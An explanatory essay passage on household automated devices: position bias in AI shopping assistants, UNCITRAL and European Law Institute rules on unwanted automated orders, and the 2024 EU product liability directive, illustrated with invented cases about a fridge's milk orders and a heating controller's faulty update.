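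These figures describe models from 2025, all of which now have successors, so they do not measure what assistants do today. In the study, when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top row, and sales shifted substantially between products. Newer models followed instructions about budget, colour and brand almost without error, and made fewer mistakes about price and rating than older ones. A successor may well be better at spotting the cheapest carton, but only a new test could show which position it favours, if any.

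In the study, the models still preferred certain positions when they received a plain text list instead of a picture, and telling them to ignore position barely helped. Telling them to put price first made them much more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick". This suggests that an assistant should ask its owner once whether she cares more about price or quality. The maker could deal with the position preference by having the assistant show the model the same products in several random orders and buy the one the model picks most often.

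The experiment was much simpler than real shopping. The models chose from only eight items, without product pages or any information about the customer. The researchers also did not test people on the same task. Human shoppers favour items at the top of a page and trust endorsements too, so the study cannot show that Marta would choose better than her fridge.

### Who is bound by an unwanted order

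When software orders something its owner did not want, the first legal question is whose order it was. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can copy into their own law. It treats software as a tool with no will of its own (UNCITRAL, 2025). A contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it (Article 5). Under Article 7, the parties can agree in advance who is treated as having placed an automated order. Otherwise, it is the person who used the system to place orders, even if the result was unexpected.

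The guide lists factors that may identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits from the action. The maker of Marta's fridge partly fits two of these, because it wrote most of the rules and collects a commission. But Marta deployed the fridge to buy her milk, and the supermarket delivers the milk to her, so a court would most likely treat the order as hers. The Model Law does not prevent her from making a claim against the maker.

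Under Article 8, an optional exception, the other party may not rely on an automated action if the person it is attributed to could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. The exception doesn't cover a person's own typing errors, and the parties can agree to exclude it.

The European Law Institute, an association that drafts proposals for lawmakers, has gone further for consumers. Its *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the model rules on digital assistants that the institute adopted that year. Under these rules, the supplier of an assistant must let the consumer confirm each purchase or object to it, or opt out entirely. Other articles deal with conflicts of interest and require suppliers to warn users about trading partners they know to be a problem. Article 22 limits when an assistant's action binds the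 consumer if she could not reasonably have expected it. As summarised, this limit depends on the consumer's expectations, while UNCITRAL's exception also depends on what the seller knew.

These rules are proposals, and they have critics. At the webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University worried that they are unfair to sellers when an assistant behaves unpredictably. She also asked whether calling assistants tools avoids the law of agency, since the rules give them several features of an agent. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some duties are too rigid and could hold back innovation. According to CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), published in February, the Commission was expected to propose its own legislation, a Digital Fairness Act, in the last quarter of 2026.

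### Sixty cartons of milk

Suppose Marta's supermarket stops selling single cartons and lists the same milk in packs of ten. The fridge orders six, as usual, and sixty cartons arrive. The bill is €96 instead of €9.60. EU law normally gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase, but goods that spoil quickly are exempt, so Marta can't simply send the fresh milk back.

Under Article 7 of the Model Law, the order is Marta's. Article 8 releases her only if two conditions are met. She meets the first because she could hardly have expected sixty cartons after a year of ordering six. If she has always bought from this supermarket, she also meets the second, because the supermarket should have known that she didn't expect the order. Its computer holds her order history, and it caused the confusion by changing the pack. If the fridge had switched to a new shop that morning, the second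 condition would probably fail, because the new shop might take her for the owner of a café. Marta would then have to pay for the same mistake only because the seller didn't know her order history.

The European Law Institute's approach would protect Marta in both cases if she could not reasonably have expected the order. The new shop, which did nothing wrong, might then be left with 54 unwanted cartons of milk worth €86.40. Tang's objection is fair here. The best answer is to let the shop or Marta recover the loss from the fridge's maker, because the maker could have prevented it by comparing each order with the previous ones. Separate rules govern compensation for injuries.

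If Marta had meant to order six but typed sixty, Article 8 would not help her, and the mistake would be mainly hers, though a confirmation showing the total price might have helped her notice it.

*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the Institute has not yet approved, offers three definitions of an unexpected outcome. An outcome may be unexpected because it falls outside the limits in the contract, because the parties could not reasonably expect it, or because it departs from the settings the user chose. The draft covers only contracts between businesses, but the same definitions can be applied to Marta's milk. The third would help her if she had set a maximum of ten cartons, but if she had left the field blank, only the second clearly would. Most people leave settings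 alone, so reasonable expectation is the better test for households.

### Four defaults compared

Lawsuits over such small purchases are rare, and good defaults would prevent most of these disputes. The table compares four defaults, and a variant of one of them, in three cases: the sixty cartons, an order for ten packets of salt instead of one (€8 instead of €0.80), and milk that costs forty cents more than necessary.

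| Default | Sixty cartons | Ten packets of salt | Dearer milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap of €50 per order | Stops the order | Misses it | Misses it |
| Confirmation above €30 | Asks | Misses it | Misses it |
| Confirmation above twice the usual quantity | Asks | Asks | Misses it |
| Disclosed ranking criteria | No help | No help | Helps if she reads them |
| Cancellation period | Helps if she notices | Helps if she notices | Helps if the notice shows the cheaper price |

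A spending cap limits the damage when other safeguards fail. But a device that reaches the cap should ask the owner what to do, because blocking an oversized milk order may leave the household with no milk. A cap per order also needs a monthly cap, since a faulty sensor could trigger a €40 order every day.

*Confirmation above a sum* follows the rule that a device should ask when a mistake would be costly. The sum alone is a crude guide, because a family's ordinary weekly shop may exceed €30, and the device's owner will soon approve it without looking. Comparing each order with past ones produces fewer and better questions. The comparison should count individual cartons rather than packs, because counting packs would also have missed the sixty cartons.

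*Disclosed ranking criteria* are the only default in the table aimed at the conflict of interest. A page stating that the fridge considers "price, availability and partner offers" is nearly useless. A line on each order would be much better, such as "€1.60 a carton. Cheapest available: €1.20. We earn 16 cents." Few makers will volunteer this, so lawmakers would have to require it. Slides from a University of Reading seminar (2023) list design features a consumer should have, including the ability to set an assistant's parameters, halt a contract and disconnect the assistant.

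*A cancellation period* lets the purchase go ahead unless the owner objects. It requires no attention from her when the order is right, but it works only if she sees the notice in time. Suppose Marta looks at her notices once a day and the fridge may order at any hour. With the 15-minute period that Amazon allowed, she would see only about one order in 96 before it was too late. With a 24-hour period she would see them all, but the milk would arrive a day later, so the fridge would have to reorder at four litres instead of three. The supermarket could avoid most of that delay by accepting cancellations until it packs the order.

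For groceries, the fridge should buy the usual product in the usual quantity without asking, choose the lowest total price, and ignore commissions when ranking offers. It should ask when the quantity, the price per litre or the product changes noticeably, and let the household cancel until the order is packed. For a first order from an unknown seller, or anything that costs more than the household normally spends in a week, it should wait for approval. The notice should appear on the fridge door as well as on Marta's phone, because her father is the one at home when the milk arrives.

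## Who answers for harm: the European product liability rules of December 2026

A device that gets a milk order wrong costs its user money, but a mistake about heating or insulin can injure somebody. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, address who should pay for harm. Philosophers still disagree about who is to blame, particularly when the device has learned its behaviour.

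### Knowledge, control and blame

Andreas Matthias set out the argument for a responsibility gap in 2004. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she knew, or should have known, what might happen and had enough control to prevent it. With an ordinary boiler, somebody usually meets both conditions. The maker knows how the boiler behaves, and an owner who ignores the manual takes the blame. But a machine that learns keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Matthias argued that its maker cannot predict its behaviour even in principle, and neither can its operator. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is morally or legally responsible for some of the harm they do.

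Matthias concludes too quickly that nobody could predict a harm because nobody could predict the behaviour that caused it. The designers of Ines's heating program could not know that her child would fall ill, but they could know that the program would sometimes misread a household. If tests show that it badly misjudges one home in 10,000 each winter and the maker sells 50,000, the maker should expect five cold homes, though it can't tell which. Critics therefore reply that makers choose to release products they cannot fully predict, and that they deserve blame if that choice was careless.

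Several people may also share the blame, such as an engineer who skipped a test, a manager who rushed the release and an owner who ignored complaints about the cold. But each share may be small, and each person can blame someone else. In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for what military robots do. A heating company could similarly name a director for each software release, who would have to explain any harm and put it right. This would not make the director blameworthy if she had taken every reasonable precaution.

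Some responsibility gaps may be no worse than ordinary accidents, such as the lightning deaths that Soltanzadeh and his colleagues describe. The philosopher John Danaher goes further and argues that a gap can be welcome when every option is terrible, because it spares a person the burden of choosing. But companies should not be excused too easily. If an untested update left homes without heating, the harm has little in common with a lightning death, because the company could have tested the update.

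*Ambient intelligence implies responsibility* (Detweiler, Dechesne and colleagues, 2012) discusses responsibility in ambient intelligence. In a home with many devices, responsibility is usually hard to assign because many people each had a little control. Loke observes that connected devices may stay in a building for years and need software upgrades over the internet, so engineers keep changing the product after it is sold. Ethics settings would give the owner some control too, but would not determine how to divide the blame.

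### Software as a product

The law can make a company pay without settling any of this. Since 1985, European manufacturers have had to compensate people for injuries from defective products even if nobody was careless. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules but keeps this approach, defending it as a fair way to divide the risks of modern technology. A maker can insure itself and spread the cost over all its customers, which an injured person can't do.

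The new rules cover products that companies first supply in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which would have left anything first supplied on the 9th outside both the old law and the new one. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, so for years two identical thermostats may come under different laws.

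Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but bare source code and information such as an e-book do not. Free, open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a business, which would normally protect the volunteers behind a home-made insulin system. A company that builds their code into a pump and sells the pump is liable for defects in that code.

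A digital service counts as a component if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer controls or has approved the connection. The European Union's examples are a voice assistant that controls other products and a service that regulates a smart fridge's temperature. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid liability by moving the software that makes decisions from the device to a server.

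An injured person can claim from the manufacturer, from a firm that sells the product under its own brand, and from the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, or, if there is neither, from the company that stores and ships the product. A shop generally has to pay only if it fails to name one of these firms or its own supplier within a month of being asked. The same rule applies to online marketplaces that present a product as though they were selling it themselves. A contract cannot take these rights away, but the injured person must sue within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and the firm responsible, and normally within ten years of the product going on sale.

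### Judging a device that changes

A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect". Courts look at what the public at large may expect, so one anxious or careless buyer does not set the standard. They also consider the needs of the intended users, other devices in the home, foreseeable misuse and the product's ability to learn. A manufacturer cannot make a dangerous product safe by adding a long list of warnings.

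The European Union rejects Matthias's legal conclusion about products that learn. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is still liable for harm that behaviour causes. It has to pay because it sold the product, even if no engineer could have foreseen the particular decision.

If a device is meant to prevent damage, its failure to do so is relevant to whether it is defective. That doesn't make every fall missed by a fall monitor a defect. If a company honestly advertises that its monitor detects 95 per cent of falls, a buyer cannot expect it to detect them all. A monitor that misses half of the falls in ordinary homes would be much harder to defend. The rules are stricter for high-risk products such as life-sustaining implants. A court may treat a defibrillator as defective without proof that the device itself is faulty if another from the same production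 series has already been proven defective.

Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a connected service under their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Manufacturers keep control for as long as they can send updates. If an update or continued learning substantially changes the product, it counts as a new product from that moment and the ten-year period for claims starts again.

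One remaining defence resembles Matthias's argument. A maker is not liable if it proves that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, whether or not its own engineers had it, could not have revealed the defect. A company might argue that no test could have revealed what its device would later learn. But if the company knew that the device could learn dangerous behaviour and set no limits on it, a court could treat the missing limits as the defect, which engineers could have discovered. Nobody yet knows how courts will decide such cases, and countries may abolish the defence for particular types of product.

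### Access to evidence

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is on the maker's servers. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence and to compile new documents from its data. The maker can also request evidence from her, which might include her household's activity records. Courts must limit both sides' requests to what is necessary and proportionate.

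Under the European Union's rules, a court presumes that a product is defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the injured person only needs to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions. This is a reasonable compromise, because the maker can examine its own software much more easily than the injured person can.

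### Late laws and a withdrawn proposal

All 27 member states had to turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had done so by June, while ten others had published drafts. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a vote in the German parliament for 8 October, and Germany's act appeared in the official gazette on 27 October.

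The German dispute was largely about evidence. At an expert hearing in April, covered in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), a business association wanted more protection for trade secrets, while a consumer federation wanted a right to information before any lawsuit. The law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted that Germany could force third parties to disclose evidence. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that parliament added the power to do so anyway, along with an expert review to protect trade secrets. The directive's preamble supports parliament's position because it leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. In Germany, a claimant can therefore seek records from a software supplier or a safety authority that she is not suing.

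Other countries were late. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) found that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not put a bill to parliament. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, although its ministry promised to be on time. Delay matters because people generally can't rely on a directive against a private company. Courts in a late country must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, but the wording may not allow everything the directive requires.

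In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software as a product too. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the commission's consultation runs until January 2027 and its final report is due late that year.

The European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive in 2022. It would have made it easier for people to sue anyone who carelessly built or used an AI system, by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems and by presuming that the carelessness had caused the system's output. This could have helped with claims for harms that product liability excludes, such as discrimination. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. National laws on fault still govern these claims.

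### A freezing weekend

In this invented case, Marta buys a heating controller in January 2027, in a country that has adopted the new rules. In February the maker sends out an automatic update written by a small software firm. The new version closes the heating valve whenever the internet connection fails. The connection fails on a freezing Friday evening, while Marta is away for the weekend and her father, who can't work the controls, is at home. By Sunday a pipe has burst and he is in hospital with hypothermia. In a similar real case, which Nick Bilton reported in the New York Times in January 2016, faulty software drained the batteries of Nest thermostats and left homes cold.

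Her father's best claim is against the device maker. The European Union specifically says that a product may be defective if it becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection. The fault came from an update under the maker's control, so the maker can't argue that the controller was safe when Marta bought it. It also can't claim that the fault was undiscoverable, because an engineer could have found it by unplugging a router. If a controller shuts off the heating in freezing weather, the malfunction is probably obvious enough for a court to presume a defect, and hypothermia is the kind of harm one would expect to follow.

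He can also sue *the software supplier*, which made the defective component. Each firm is liable to him for the full amount, though he can collect it only once. The supplier is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the maker's instructions, for example an order to close the valve whenever the connection failed. If the supplier is a small firm, its contract with the maker may stop the maker from recovering the money from it, but this does not affect his claim against either firm.

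*The installer* provided a service, which the directive does not cover. Merely fitting the controller does not make him liable as a manufacturer. If he wired it badly, Marta or her father would have to sue under ordinary national law, and usually prove that he was careless. If he also sold the controller, he could be liable as a distributor if he failed to identify the firm responsible for it.

The energy company is not liable just because it supplied the gas. It could be liable as a manufacturer if it had sold the controller under its own name. It could also be liable if it ran a remote heating service that the maker had approved and that service caused the defect. The mere technical possibility of connecting to the controller is not enough. The internet provider is not liable under these rules, because internet access does not count as part of the product.

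The directive covers only some of the family's losses:

| Loss | Amount | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Her father's treatment and care | €6,000 | Yes |
| His pain and suffering | €4,000 | If national law compensates it |
| Marta's water-damaged furniture | €2,500 | Yes |
| Recovering family photographs from her flooded laptop | €300 | Yes |
| Wages Marta loses while caring for him | €900 | If national law compensates indirect victims |
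| The controller itself | €200 | No |
| Wasted gas in the week before, from another fault in the update | €150 | No, because it is a purely financial loss |

Of the €14,050 total, €8,800 is clearly covered, €4,900 depends on national law and €350 is excluded. The new directive removes the 1985 rules' €500 threshold for property damage. A mistaken grocery order would also be a purely financial loss. If the update had exposed her father's daily routine to strangers, he would need to claim under data protection law.

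### When the owner has changed a default

Suppose the maker's server alerts a neighbour by default whenever a controller goes offline, but Marta had turned the alert off after two false alarms. With the alert on, the neighbour would probably have found her father on Friday night. A court decides that Marta was 30 per cent at fault.

The European Union's rules allow compensation to be reduced when the injured person, or someone he is responsible for, was at fault. Marta's father isn't responsible for his adult daughter, so she counts as a third party, and her mistake does not reduce his claim. If national law compensates him for his pain, he receives the full €10,000. National law may then let the maker recover €3,000 from Marta. Her own claim for the furniture and photographs can fall by 30 per cent, from €2,800 to €1,960.

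This is a good rule for shared homes. Marta's father did not choose the setting and may not have known about it, so his compensation should not depend on how well she managed an app. The rule may not help him much, though, if the maker recovers its €3,000 from money that Marta would have spent on his care.

The result changes if there was no faulty update and Marta set the minimum temperature to 5 °C herself. The controller then followed her setting, and the public can reasonably expect such a setting because empty homes need protection from frost. Her father would have to argue that the design was unsafe, perhaps because the controller did not prompt her to say whether anyone was staying at home. That argument would be much stronger if the maker advertised the controller for older people's homes. Otherwise Marta would bear most of the blame.

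### The same weekend in an American court

In the United States, product liability is mainly a matter of state law, so the result depends on where Marta lives. Most states make companies pay for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness, at least for manufacturing faults. For design faults, the standard is often closer to negligence. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of American law, the claimant must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Some states instead consider whether the product was as safe as ordinary consumers would expect.

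Suppose the maker has sold 200,000 controllers and the fault will freeze one home in 20,000, or ten homes. At $14,000 each, the expected loss is $140,000. If it would have cost $100,000 to engineer the controller to keep the heating on when the connection fails, the safer design was worth it, and a court weighing costs against risks would probably find the controller defective.

American law is less certain to treat software alone as a product. The Restatement mainly covers tangible goods, and courts have disagreed about apps. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over Character Technologies' chatbot app to go forward. Marta's father has an easier case because the software came with a physical controller. But American courts usually ask whether a product was defective when it was sold, and this one became dangerous a month later. His lawyers would probably also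 claim that the maker was negligent in testing and releasing the update.

The installer would face an ordinary negligence claim, much as in Europe. The energy company might have more protection, since some states let utilities limit their liability for ordinary negligence in their regulator-approved terms. The maker's terms might require Marta to use private arbitration, but her father, who never accepted them, could often still go to court.

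Marta's change to the default could cost her father more in America, where many states have restricted or abolished the rule that makes each defendant liable for the whole loss. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, he could collect $7,000 of his $10,000 from the maker and would have to sue his daughter for the rest. But American lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, plaintiffs have broad access to evidence before trial, and a jury may award punitive damages if the company knew about the fault and hid it. He would be more likely to win a very large sum in America, though the European rules give him a more predictable way to recover his actual losses.

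### What a payment leaves undone

In the heating case, liability and blame may fall on different people. If the maker tested the update thoroughly but missed a rare defect, it should pay, but its engineers may not deserve blame. If a manager ignored a warning to release the update by Friday, he deserves blame even though the company's insurer pays the compensation.

The maker also owes the family an explanation. Lawyers can get evidence through court-ordered disclosure, but most cases settle, and a settlement may require silence. The only judgments the European Union requires governments to publish are final ones from higher courts, so the public may learn nothing from a settled claim. The maker should send every affected household a short account of what failed, who approved the update and what has changed.

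An apology should come from someone with authority over the decision, such as the director responsible for the release. Companies often avoid apologising because they fear a court will treat an apology as an admission, but they can describe a mistake honestly without conceding every legal claim. Marta should apologise to her father for turning off the alert, whether or not a court orders her to pay damages.

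Compensation alone may not make the maker change the design. In the American example, fixing the fault costs $100,000 and prevents losses of $140,000. If only one family in three claims, the maker expects to pay about $47,000 and saves money by not fixing the fault. Safety authorities therefore need the power to order recalls and corrections. The European rules do remove one reason to delay a fix, since releasing an update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

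Many wrongs in a home cause no harm that the directive covers. A woman's former partner might keep lowering her heating from his phone. If the stress caused her medically recognised psychological harm, the directive would cover it, but because he used the ordinary controls, she would have to prove that the device was defective for giving her no way to remove his access. If she was only cold, frightened and unable to control the heating in her own bedroom, she would have no claim against the maker under these rules.
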